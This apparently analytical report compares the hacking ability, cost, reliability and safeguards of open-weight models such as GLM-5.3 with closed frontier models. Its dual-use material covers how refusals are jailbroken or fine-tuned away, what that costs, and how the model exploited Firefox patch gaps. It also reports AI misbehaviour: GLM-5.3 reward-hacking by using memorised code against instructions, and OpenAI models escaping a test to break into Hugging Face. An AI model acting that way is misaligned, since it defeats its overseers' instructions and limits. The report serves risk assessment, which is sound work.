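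In results reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws in code but was worse at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can review code, find flaws and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. On ExploitBench, which gives the model a flaw to turn into an attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Mythos 5 scored 78.0.

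Z.AI also ran a timed test of attack development. GLM-5.3 had completed 105 tasks after two hours and 130 after six, while Mythos 5 had completed 181 and 247. The open model completed 58 per cent as many tasks as the closed one in the first two hours, but only 38 per cent as many (25 against 66) in the remaining four. The tasks left by then were presumably harder. The closed model's advantage also grew over time on AISI's range.

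Even the tie on CyberGym may be unreliable, because the benchmark uses known vulnerabilities and a model may remember the code that contains them. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found this in a different test, where it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Sometimes the remembered code supplied an early clue, and sometimes it supported a finding that the model had already made. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the knowledge is in the weights.

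Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory may inflate both CyberGym scores without favouring either model. But a tie between two models that remember the same public code would be weaker evidence of how they compare on a company's private software, which neither has seen.

Outside testers agreed that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That fits the ExploitBench results, where GLM-5.2 scored between 21 and 24 per cent and Z.AI measured 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3. In September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Anthropic's own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), likened it to Mythos Preview in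 its ability to build complete exploits without human help.

If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview, it lagged by about four months, from April to August. The research group Epoch AI estimates a longer lag. GLM-5.3 leads the open models on Epoch's index of hacking ability, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counted from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

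Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of closed model. Z.AI compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, while Anthropic compared it with the older Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 could trail Mythos 5 and still resemble Mythos Preview, and Z.AI's score of 54.4 on ExploitBench is close to the 57.2 that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The companies' interests may also have affected how they presented the results, since Z.AI wanted its model to look strong and Anthropic was arguing that releasing such a model with weak safeguards was dangerous. But neither account is purely self-serving. Z.AI published an exploit score on which it clearly lost, and Anthropic's comparison implies that a free model had nearly caught up with one of its own.

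Epoch AI combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one score, and most of them measure how well a model builds exploits. A model that does well on two or three of these benchmarks can still score lower overall than a competing model.

The closed frontier doesn't advance smoothly, which also complicates converting scores into months. On Epoch's index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Suppose the best closed model scored 100 points in February and 130 in April. An open model that scores 128 in August has strictly matched only the February model, so its lag is six months. If it scored 130, its lag would be four months, though an attacker would hardly notice the two-point difference. When the frontier has just jumped, the gap in scores or completed tasks is a better guide to uplift than the gap in months.

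A model's lag in general ability also doesn't show how far it lags in hacking. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index, while GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months in hacking. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, but similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, a model four months older.

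The 93-day lag that Raschka gives for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore may not hold for cyberattacks. Moonshot's early benchmark data suggest the model may be better than GLM-5.3 at exploiting vulnerabilities. If so, the gap in hacking ability has probably narrowed again since August, unless the closed models improved as quickly.

### Peak ability and reliability

A model's peak ability is the hardest thing it can do at least once, and its reliability is how often it succeeds. Many headline results measure peak ability. In October, Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios based on real incidents that required it to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover when something failed. It completed three at least once.

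In those three, GLM-5.3 used its access to one application to reach a network's internal services, built other routes when it needed them and coordinated its work across several machines. It also wrote and repaired its own scripts to extract the target data. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had earlier seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

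Models with very different success rates can often get the same score on a test that counts a scenario as solved if the model completes it at least once. In ten attempts, a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time is practically certain of one. The more reliable model would be more useful to an attacker with a single chance at a target.

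Small differences in reliability add up over a long task, as in the earlier example of a twenty-step task. On the same assumptions, the chance of completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones is the chance of completing one step raised to the power of 32:

- 95 per cent per step: 0.95³² ≈ 19 per cent
- 99 per cent per step: 0.99³² ≈ 72 per cent

The same formula also converts success rates for full runs into success rates per step. Kimi K3 finished one run in ten, which corresponds to about 93 per cent per step. The best closed models finished six and seven runs in ten, or between 98 and 99 per cent per step. Many people would have called a gap of five or six points on a single-step benchmark near-parity, yet the closed models completed the full attack six or seven times as often.

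The formula is only a rough guide, because some steps are harder than others. At 93 per cent per step, a model would on average complete about 12 steps before its first failure, but Kimi K3 got through 17. Its failures probably came mostly at a few difficult steps late in the attack. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 suggests the same. A skilled person who took over at the hard step and then handed the work back might remove much of the open model's disadvantage, but a novice could not. Novices therefore probably have more reason than experts to prefer the more reliable closed model, if they can get past its safeguards.

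With only ten runs, luck can also affect the results substantially. A model with a true success rate of 25% would complete at most one of ten runs about a quarter of the time. The gap in average steps, 17 against 28.5, supports the conclusion that the closed models were better, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

An attacker can make up for low reliability by trying again. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a one-in-ten chance of success each time needs 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, while one with a seven-in-ten chance needs two. Someone running an open model privately can make many attempts if they are cheap and harmless, as when testing an exploit on their own copy of a browser. AISI also found the open models considerably cheaper per run at advertised prices. But on a real company's network, each failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can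 then block the attack. Reliability therefore matters more for break-ins than for preparation done privately.

Protections on the closed model can cancel most of this advantage. In the worked example, which uses invented figures, a skilled actor would prefer a closed model to an open one that succeeds one time in ten only if the closed model succeeded about two times in three. A closed model that succeeded in seven runs out of ten, against Kimi K3's one, would only just meet that threshold.

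Reliability also includes doing what the user asked. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output memorised code. The model repeatedly output it anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular interpreted this as reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a result it got by breaking a rule the task depended on. A grader who checked only the answers would have marked these runs as successes.

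That could matter to criminals as well as to companies. An attacker might tell a model to stay off certain machines or avoid actions likely to be noticed, and a model that ignored such an instruction could expose the operation. The results do not establish an advantage for closed models, however. They cover only GLM-5.3's behaviour with one kind of instruction, and the OpenAI models that escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face did not stay within their limits either.

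### Attacks on Firefox and Chrome

An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the job. In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on one such job, using a well-known weakness in how software companies publish security fixes. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox fixes before the updates reach users. During this "patch gap", anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix can attack users who don't have the update yet.

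In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor's computer. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

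In one attempt, after reading the fix, GLM-5.3 worked out how to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file. It then diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added further stages until the attack worked. Against the most recent versions, it had to combine the newly fixed flaw with a separate, unpublished one. Kimi K3 had failed to assemble this kind of attack on ExploitBench in July, although the tasks and the browser were different.

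An open model does not need to match Mythos 5 on ExploitBench to succeed at this attack. If an open model already compromises every version it tries, a closed one can make the attack faster or cheaper but can do little to make it more likely to succeed. Of these tests, this result most strongly supports the conclusion that a closed model adds no risk, and it comes from an open model that trails on the relevant benchmark.

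The same researchers failed to break into Chrome with GLM-5.3, despite spending about $100,000 on computing. They caution that better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. They also note that they haven't tested whether an open model can work backwards from patches for Windows, whose source code isn't public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A closed model may still have an advantage on these harder targets, but Epoch did not run one in the same set-up, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

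The Firefox result also depended on work that most attackers would have to do for themselves. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. CAISI likewise ran GLM-5.2 on its own rented servers with data-centre chips and supplied the agent software. AISI started each model inside a network designed to have a route through it. A capability score therefore does not measure how many people could get the model working or what it would cost them.

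For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards, so that refusals would not lower the scores. That is the right way to measure what a closed model can do, but the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have those safeguards, and Mythos Preview had no public version. An outsider choosing between GLM-5.2 and a closed model in July 2026 could not simply have picked the closed model that scored 57.2 on ExploitBench.

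## Hardware, price and agent software

GLM-5.3 downloads as 141 files of weights, which need a large enough machine to run. An attack also takes agent software, a copy of the target to practise on, and money for failed attempts. Testers arrange all of this before they record a score. An attacker who can't do the same will get less from an open-weight model than from an equally capable closed one that works as soon as they log in.

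### Fitting the model into memory

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory. The space they need is simple to calculate:

**memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

Sources give different parameter counts for GLM-5.3. The news site KrASIA gives 743 billion, Z.AI's headline figure for the GLM-5 family is 744 billion, and Z.AI's repository page for the model, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists 753 billion. The repository figure is the best one for estimating memory needs, because it counts everything in the files. The extra parameters are probably a single additional layer that drafts text ahead of the main model to speed it up. Such a layer would contain 257 small networks of about 38 million parameters each, based on dimensions listed by the research firm SemiAnalysis. That totals 9.7 billion parameters, nearly the same as the difference.

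At 8 bits, each parameter takes one byte, so 744 billion parameters need 744 GB. The released files total 756 GB because they include the extra layer and store about two billion parameters at 16 bits. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 GB of memory (141 GB per chip), so the model fits on one server, with about 370 GB left for the text it is processing.

In April, Lambert guessed that renting about 100 high-end chips would cost $10,000 a day, or about $100 per chip. At that rate, the eight-chip server would cost around $800 a day. Prices vary with the chip and the seller, but a small criminal group could clearly afford to rent such a server for a weekend.

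Quantization stores each of a model's parameters in fewer bits, which shrinks the files but somewhat reduces the model's quality. The table uses the sizes of the quantized versions that the German technology site KIberblick lists in *GLM-5.3* (2026).

| Nominal bits per parameter | Size | Fits on eight H200s (1,128 GB)? | Fits on a 512 GB desktop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,508 GB | No | No |
| 8 (Z.AI's release) | 756 GB | Yes | No |
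| 4 | 467 GB | Yes | Barely |
| 2 | 254 GB | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 217 GB | Yes | Yes |

Compressing a model from 16 bits to 8 seems to reduce its performance very little. CAISI tested the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.AI appeared to serve that version to its customers. It checked that compression had not significantly reduced performance by reproducing Z.AI's published scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test.

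The loss of quality at 4 bits is harder to judge. PhalaCloud's *GLM-5.3-W4AFP8*, a 4-bit version made for servers, scored 91.9 on GPQA Diamond, against a reference score of 91.7 for the original. But GPQA Diamond is close to saturation, so it would hide moderate damage. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the compressed model scored 73.0 against 76.3. PhalaCloud also measured how well the compressed model predicted recorded coding sessions. The result implies that it gave the correct next token a probability about 24 per cent lower, on average, than the 16-bit original did. An attack involves long inputs and a lot of code, so these losses matter more than the GPQA result. However, PhalaCloud did not test hacking. KIberblick expects a marked loss of quality from the 1-bit version.

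The 512 GB desktop in the table is an Apple Mac Studio, which costs a little over €10,000. It could load the 4-bit version with 45 GB to spare. Saxe's claim that a bedroom machine can run a trillion-parameter model probably depends on similar compression, since a trillion parameters at 4 bits take 500 GB.

A machine that can load a model may still run it slowly. GLM-5.3's quickest attack on Firefox took 12 hours through a commercial service. A home machine a tenth as fast would need five days, by which time Mozilla might have shipped the fix.

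Larger models are harder to host. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz, so it would need three eight-chip servers at 8 bits or two at 4 bits. But a model can improve without getting larger. Z.AI made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, which more than doubled the model's ExploitBench score without adding parameters. Anyone already renting a server for GLM-5.2 could run GLM-5.3 on it.

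### Third-party hosts

An attacker who doesn't need privacy can avoid the hardware problem by paying someone else to run the model. Z.AI sells GLM-5.3 through its API at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also sells coding subscriptions from $18 a month. Third-party hosts also offer open models. AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open models it tested, so its long simulated attacks did not depend on access to Z.AI or DeepSeek.

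GLM-5.3's licence puts few limits on hosts. A company that sells access to the model must pass a safety review by Z.AI only if it and its affiliates earn more than $10 billion in a year. The largest cloud companies exceed that threshold.

In the earlier worked example, only 20 per cent of novices could run the open-weight model, and everything the closed model added came from the other 80 per cent. That 20 per cent looks too low for a model like GLM-5.3, because hosting companies can run it for the user. Someone who can open an account with Anthropic can probably open one with a host, and a subscription to the open developer's own coding product is no harder to use.

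An attacker who uses a hosted model gives up privacy, because the host can see and record requests. KIberblick argues that anyone who can assemble the hardware could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial model, so the release lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest. The argument holds for money, but KIberblick also notes that no provider can block a self-hosted model, and for some attackers that is the whole reason to buy the hardware. The attackers who pay for self-hosting are therefore mainly those with the most to hide, and many of them can afford it.

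Hosting an open model takes less technical skill than it once did. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published after the July break-in at Hugging Face, is a practical guide for security teams on hosting one themselves. Nvidia distributes *GLM-5.2* in a package prepared for its chips. Both are meant for legitimate users, but an attacker can use them too.

### Price per token and price per success

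AISI compared each open model with the older closed model closest to it in ability. The second row of the table covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack run of 100 million tokens | $85 | $46 | $85 | $1.19 |
| Each task that both models always solved | $15.17 | $6.12 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

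AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, and its actual costs may have differed because it used other hosts for the open models.

The two rows give different ratios because models use different numbers of tokens to do the same job. GLM-5.2 was 1.8 times cheaper than Opus 4.6 per run but 2.5 times cheaper per task. If the mix of input and output was similar, GLM-5.2 used about a quarter fewer tokens than Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per run but only 45 times cheaper per task, which suggests it used about 60 per cent more tokens than Opus 4.5.

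A model with a lower price per token can still have a higher price per task. On a general index of AI ability, GLM-5.2 scored 51 at about $0.37 per task, while the closed Grok 4.5 scored 54 at $0.31, according to the design company ZURB. Grok's price per output token was higher, but it used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 43,000 for GLM-5.2. Another closed model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched GLM-5.2's score at $0.21 per task.

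Failures also cost money. If attempts are independent and the attacker can keep trying,

**expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success**

At AISI's prices, GLM-5.2 is cheaper per success than a closed model costing $85 a run if it succeeds at least 54 per cent as often. DeepSeek V4-Pro needs to succeed only 1.4 per cent as often. On the hardest tasks, even a much lower price may not make up for a lower success rate. Suppose an open model costs $46 a run and completes a long attack one time in ten, while a closed model costs $85 and completes it seven times in ten. The open model then costs $460 per success and the closed one about $121. If the open model cannot complete one of the steps at all, running it more times will not help.

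AISI's cost per task excludes these cases because it includes only tasks that both models always solved. The figures show what an attacker saves on work the open model can already do reliably.

For that work, the open model is now often cheaper. The advantage also extends beyond hacking and the older models that AISI compared. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the same general index at $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60 per cent of the price. There are exceptions, such as Grok 4.5, and prices change with every release.

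How much the saving matters depends on the attacker's plans. An attacker with a single valuable target will hardly care whether a task costs $6 or $15, but one checking 10,000 small companies for the same weakness might care a great deal. At AISI's prices per solved task, 10,000 tasks would cost $2,800 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $125,000 with Opus 4.5. Price therefore favours the open model most in cheap, repetitive crime. Such crime would also give a closed model's developer the most requests in which to notice a pattern.

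### One model in different agent software

A language model only produces text, so it needs agent software to act on a computer. The software gives the model a list of available tools and prompts it for the next step. When the model writes a command, the software runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back. This repeats until the model finishes or the budget runs out. If the conversation gets too long for the model to process at once, the software has to shorten it, usually by summarising the older parts. Some programs also check the model's work or run several attempts in parallel.

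Poor agent software can make a good model perform badly. It might cut off an error message that the model needed, or summarize earlier steps and leave out a password that the model found 50 steps before. The effect on marginal risk depends on whether a closed developer's software gives its model an advantage that an attacker with an open model can't reproduce.

An attacker can often use the same software. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on the user's computer and can work with other companies' models. Z.AI used it to test *GLM-5*, an earlier open model, on the 1,507 tasks of the CyberGym security benchmark. According to KrASIA, GLM-5.3 running in Claude Code came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects.

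The choice of agent software changes some scores more than others. SemiAnalysis reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 in the agent program Terminus-2 and 82.7, its best result, in Claude Code. The 1.7-point difference is small, but both programs are competent and the model solved most of the tasks in either one, so this comparison was unlikely to show a larger effect.

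The effect seems to be greater in harder security work. In May, Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* compared open models with Claude Opus at finding software flaws, using Claude Code and other agent software. The open models trailed on the harder targets, but good agent software closed most of the gap. One open model, GLM-5.1, matched Opus throughout. If this holds for other attacks, some of the gap on tests with basic agent software comes from that software, and an attacker can remove that part of the gap by choosing a better program.

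Differences in software also make published scores hard to compare. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets. So when two models' scores match, one tester may have put in more effort than the other. A fair comparison would run each model in the best software available for it, because a capable attacker would do the same.

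Iozzo also found that post-training, the training a developer does after the main run, mattered more than a model's architecture. GLM-5.1 has the same base model as GLM-5, and GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, while GLM-5.3 scored 28.3. Some of the skill of working in agent software, such as recovering from errors and keeping to a plan, therefore comes from training and is stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it.

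Weights alone don't make an attack system, as Lambert said, but most of the software that turns them into one is also easy to get. An attacker cannot copy whatever the closed model itself does better. Fable 5 still beat GLM-5.3 on FrontierSWE when GLM-5.3 ran in Anthropic's own tool. A closed developer could also keep special security tools on its servers, although nobody has published a measurement of how much those would add. A good way to test the limits of copying would be to run one open model on AISI's long attacks in several agent programs and see whether it still stalls at the same step.

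### What Epoch AI's browser attacks took

Epoch AI's experiment, in which GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, shows most clearly what an attacker would need. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, so they needed no chips of their own. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they gave the model only a copy of the browser, a few simple tools, public information and one opening instruction to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. The model then worked without further help.

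Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements when it publishes the code, so GLM-5.3 first had to work out which changes were security fixes. It then chose which flaws to use and how to combine them. In a real attack, the finished web page might expose a visitor's saved passwords or login cookies.

The model never refused, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.AI's, stopped the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but say their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's. Renting the model instead of self-hosting it did not hinder the work, at least with these providers.

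The experiment is also evidence that an attacker doesn't need a closed developer's polished agent software, since a few simple tools were enough. If GLM-5.3's price per token had been higher by the ratio of Opus 4.6's price to GLM-5.2's, each attack would have cost about $1,850 instead of $1,000, which would hardly have changed who could afford it.

Succeeding against six versions of Firefox is less impressive than succeeding against six separate browsers, because successive versions share most of their code. The versions were 156.0, 157.0 and 158.0, plus one minor update to each. GLM-5.3 also needed the same unpublished flaw for each of the most recent versions. It rediscovered the flaw in every attempt, which is good evidence of reliability. But Epoch reported the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks substantially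 harder, so the $1,000 price may already be out of date.

About $100,000 of attempts and preparation produced no successful attack on Chrome. If half of that had paid for 50 independent attempts at $1,000 each, and the true success rate had been 6 per cent, there would have been only about a 5 per cent chance that all 50 would fail. On those assumptions, a successful attack on Chrome would probably cost at least $17,000 with this model and method, if it was possible at all. Ament and colleagues do not conclude that Chrome is safer than Firefox.

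Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the closed Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. Comparing that with GLM-5.3's six out of six doesn't show which model is better at building exploits, because the two experiments measured success differently. Anthropic counted success patch by patch and required the exploit to run the attacker's code, while GLM-5.3 could choose among the available fixes and only had to steal a file.

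### Whether the set-up cost is a lasting barrier

The six successful attacks account for about $6,000 of the more than $100,000 that Epoch spent on Firefox. Few individuals could afford the rest, but an established criminal group might.

The cost per attack falls quickly if the preparation can be reused. With $94,000 of preparation and $1,000 for each attack, six attacks cost about $16,700 each. Firefox now ships updates every week, so an attacker who wanted a working exploit for every release would need about 52 a year. These would cost about $2,800 each if the method kept working.

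A criminal could skip some of the preparation. Epoch had to show that the model could succeed using only information from before each release, and without endangering anyone. A criminal doesn't have to prove anything and can test on an ordinary copy of Firefox. Experienced people may also need much less preparation. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes a test in which one Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. That hour doesn't include the researcher's years of training or the time spent building the isolated test systems that Anthropic already had.

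The parts that do carry over are mostly software and instructions, which cost almost nothing to copy. One group could build a test environment, work out which prompts succeed and sell the result to people who could not have made it themselves. Saxe predicted this kind of market. Only the first attacker would have to spend $100,000, and the rest would pay much less.

But copied preparation goes out of date. Mozilla's October fix removed a flaw that the most recent attacks depended on, and a new target may need a new environment. An exploit for a browser that updates weekly is useful for only a few days, except against people who are slow to update. The researchers worry more about phones and routers, because fixes can take weeks or months to reach users, which would give attackers longer to benefit from the same work. Epoch has not tested GLM-5.3 on those devices.

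Neither Epoch nor a seller of ready-made tools would cover all of an attacker's costs. Anthropic points out that a real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. An attacker who uses a malicious web page, for example, has to get someone to visit it.

All of these requirements reduce absolute risk, but most of them apply equally to someone using a closed model, who also has to practise on a copy of the browser and attract victims to a web page. The closed model has an advantage in set-up only if it can do more of the work itself, or if its product includes something that the open model's users would have to build. A useful follow-up to Epoch's experiment would give an open and a closed model to people with no security training and an empty computer, and measure the time and money they spend from there.

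## Safeguard tests

An attacker who has a model running still has to get it to help, and capability tests mostly skip this step. In a safeguard test, testers leave the model's protections on and count how often it helps with harmful requests.

The comparison is most useful when each model has the protections a real user would encounter. A self-hosted open-weight model has only its trained refusals, while a closed model also has its developer's filters. If the closed model refuses more often, the test doesn't show whether its training or its filters made the difference. The cause makes no difference to an attacker, but it matters to a developer considering publishing the model's weights, because the release would include the trained refusals but not the filters.

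### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI ran three safeguard tests on GLM-5.2. It hosted the model itself without adding filters, and compared it with the public versions of GPT-5.5 and several Claude Opus models, which had filters.

The first test had 30 requests for help with hacking, such as planning an attack or evading defences, and each one stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept the most effective one for each model, but GLM-5.2 still refused most requests. The best jailbreak also tended to reduce the relevant detail in GLM-5.2's responses, which CAISI measured because a vague answer doesn't help an attacker much.

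The second test used ten ExploitBench tasks, in which the model works on an exploit for up to 300 turns. CAISI counted how many turns passed before the model or a filter stopped the work. GLM-5.2 never refused, in clear contrast to the first test, although a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6 per cent chance of refusing none of the ten. CAISI attributes the lack of refusals to safeguards that do not fully prevent help with attacks when nothing in the request is overtly malicious. The refusals in the first test are therefore weak evidence that GLM-5.2 would refuse the technical work in a real attack.

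In the third test, on sensitive biology, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the test does not show that GLM-5.2's help was more useful.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found an even sharper contrast. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. CAISI got refusals from GLM-5.2, probably because its 30 requests included an explicit criminal purpose, which benchmark tasks seldom do.

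On SaferAI's hacking tasks, the chance of getting help was close to 100 per cent with GLM-5.2 and close to zero with Opus 4.7, at least for someone who made no special effort to get past the safeguards. That difference would outweigh almost any advantage Opus 4.7 had in ability. Strict refusals also stop defenders, as Hugging Face's staff found when they investigated the July break-in.

Safeguards on other recent open-weight models barely impeded the UK AI Security Institute in its tests, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused. The research organisation FAR.AI tested the same DeepSeek model against attackers with little skill. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that these attackers got past the safeguards 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every area, including cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical and biological weapons. This is a poor result, because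 trained refusals should work best against unskilled users.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Z.AI put more effort into safeguards for GLM-5.3, delaying the release of the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen them, as Axios reported. The company told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is part of the released weights. It had some effect, because the released model refused more than 90 per cent of clearly harmful requests when Anthropic made them outright.

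Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic then tried simple techniques for getting past the refusals in simulated attacks, making 50 attempts with each variant. The techniques worked 64 to 100 per cent of the time on GLM-5.3 but never on Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk, who writes about running AI models locally, breaks down the result by technique.

| What the technique requires | GLM-5.3 helped | Claude, through Anthropic's service |
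|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 64% | Refused |
| A kind of access that Anthropic's service does not allow | 92% | Not possible |
| Changes to the weights | 100% | Not possible |

Only the first row compares the two models under the same attack. The other rows show that an open model gives an attacker a real advantage, but they are not evidence that Claude's trained refusals are stronger. Someone who stole Claude's weights might be able to remove its refusals just as easily. The 64 per cent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 50 attempts, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 76 per cent.

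Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. It also designed the test that its own product passed. Its description of GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards" is harsh for a model that refuses most outright requests. Vonk suggests that this description and Z.AI's account of its two weeks of safety work can both be true, because whatever Z.AI added could be removed.

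Evidence from outside Anthropic supports the direction of the result, however. CAISI, SaferAI and FAR.AI, which do not sell competing models, all found weak safeguards in other Chinese open models. Epoch AI also met no refusals when it used GLM-5.3, accessed through commercial providers, to attack Firefox. The size of the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude is less certain because only Anthropic has measured it.

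In the worked example, which uses invented figures, a novice who gets the open model's help has a 1 per cent chance of completing the task, compared with 0.1 per cent overall for a novice using the protected closed model. If a third-party host runs the open model, the novice does better with it unless its refusals stop more than nine attempts in ten. GLM-5.3's refusals roughly meet that standard when someone simply asks for help with a crime, but they stop only about one attempt in three when the person knows the technique in the first row.

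### Removing refusals from the weights

Training a model to refuse does not erase its knowledge. Most of that knowledge comes from pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text, and developers usually add refusal training later. Anyone who has the weights can alter the model until it stops refusing, and most of its knowledge will remain.

Anthropic removed the refusals from GLM-5.3 to see how much effort it would take. According to Vonk, the work used about 2,200 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour) and cost roughly $4,400. Afterwards the model refused only 2 to 12 per cent of clearly harmful requests. Anthropic estimates that a team that had done this before would need about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200.

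On a rented eight-chip server, 2,200 GPU hours would take eleven and a half days and 600 would take about three. At the $100 per chip per day implied by Lambert's guess, they would cost about $9,200 and $2,500, far less than the more than $100,000 that Epoch spent on its Firefox experiment. Skill is probably a greater obstacle than cost. Anthropic's estimates are for specialists, and a criminal who had never trained a model might take much longer or damage the model.

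But only one skilled person has to remove a model's safeguards, because others can then download the modified copy without knowing how it was made. If a thousand people download a copy that cost $4,400 to make, that works out to $4.40 each. Modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and have adapted others for malicious tasks.

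Reputable hosts are unlikely to offer a modified copy, so a novice who depends on them still has to get past the original model's refusals. A group with its own server can run the modified copy instead. Using a modified copy also carries a risk for the attacker, who has little assurance of what else a stranger changed in it. Casper and colleagues warn that when a model passes between many people, any of them can add harmful behaviour, including a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

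Removing the refusals did not lower GLM-5.3's score on science questions. This suggests that the model kept its general knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that it kept its hacking ability, since GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview scored almost the same on those questions. An attacker could accept a small loss of ability in exchange for a model that almost never refuses.

Researchers are working on training methods that make refusals harder to remove. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them burdensome. A cost of $1,200 to $4,400 might deter a curious individual but not a ransomware gang, and even the individual can avoid it by using a published copy with the refusals already removed.

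### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Since attackers can remove refusals, a developer needs to know what its model could do without them before it publishes the weights. OpenAI studied this for gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals and also trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

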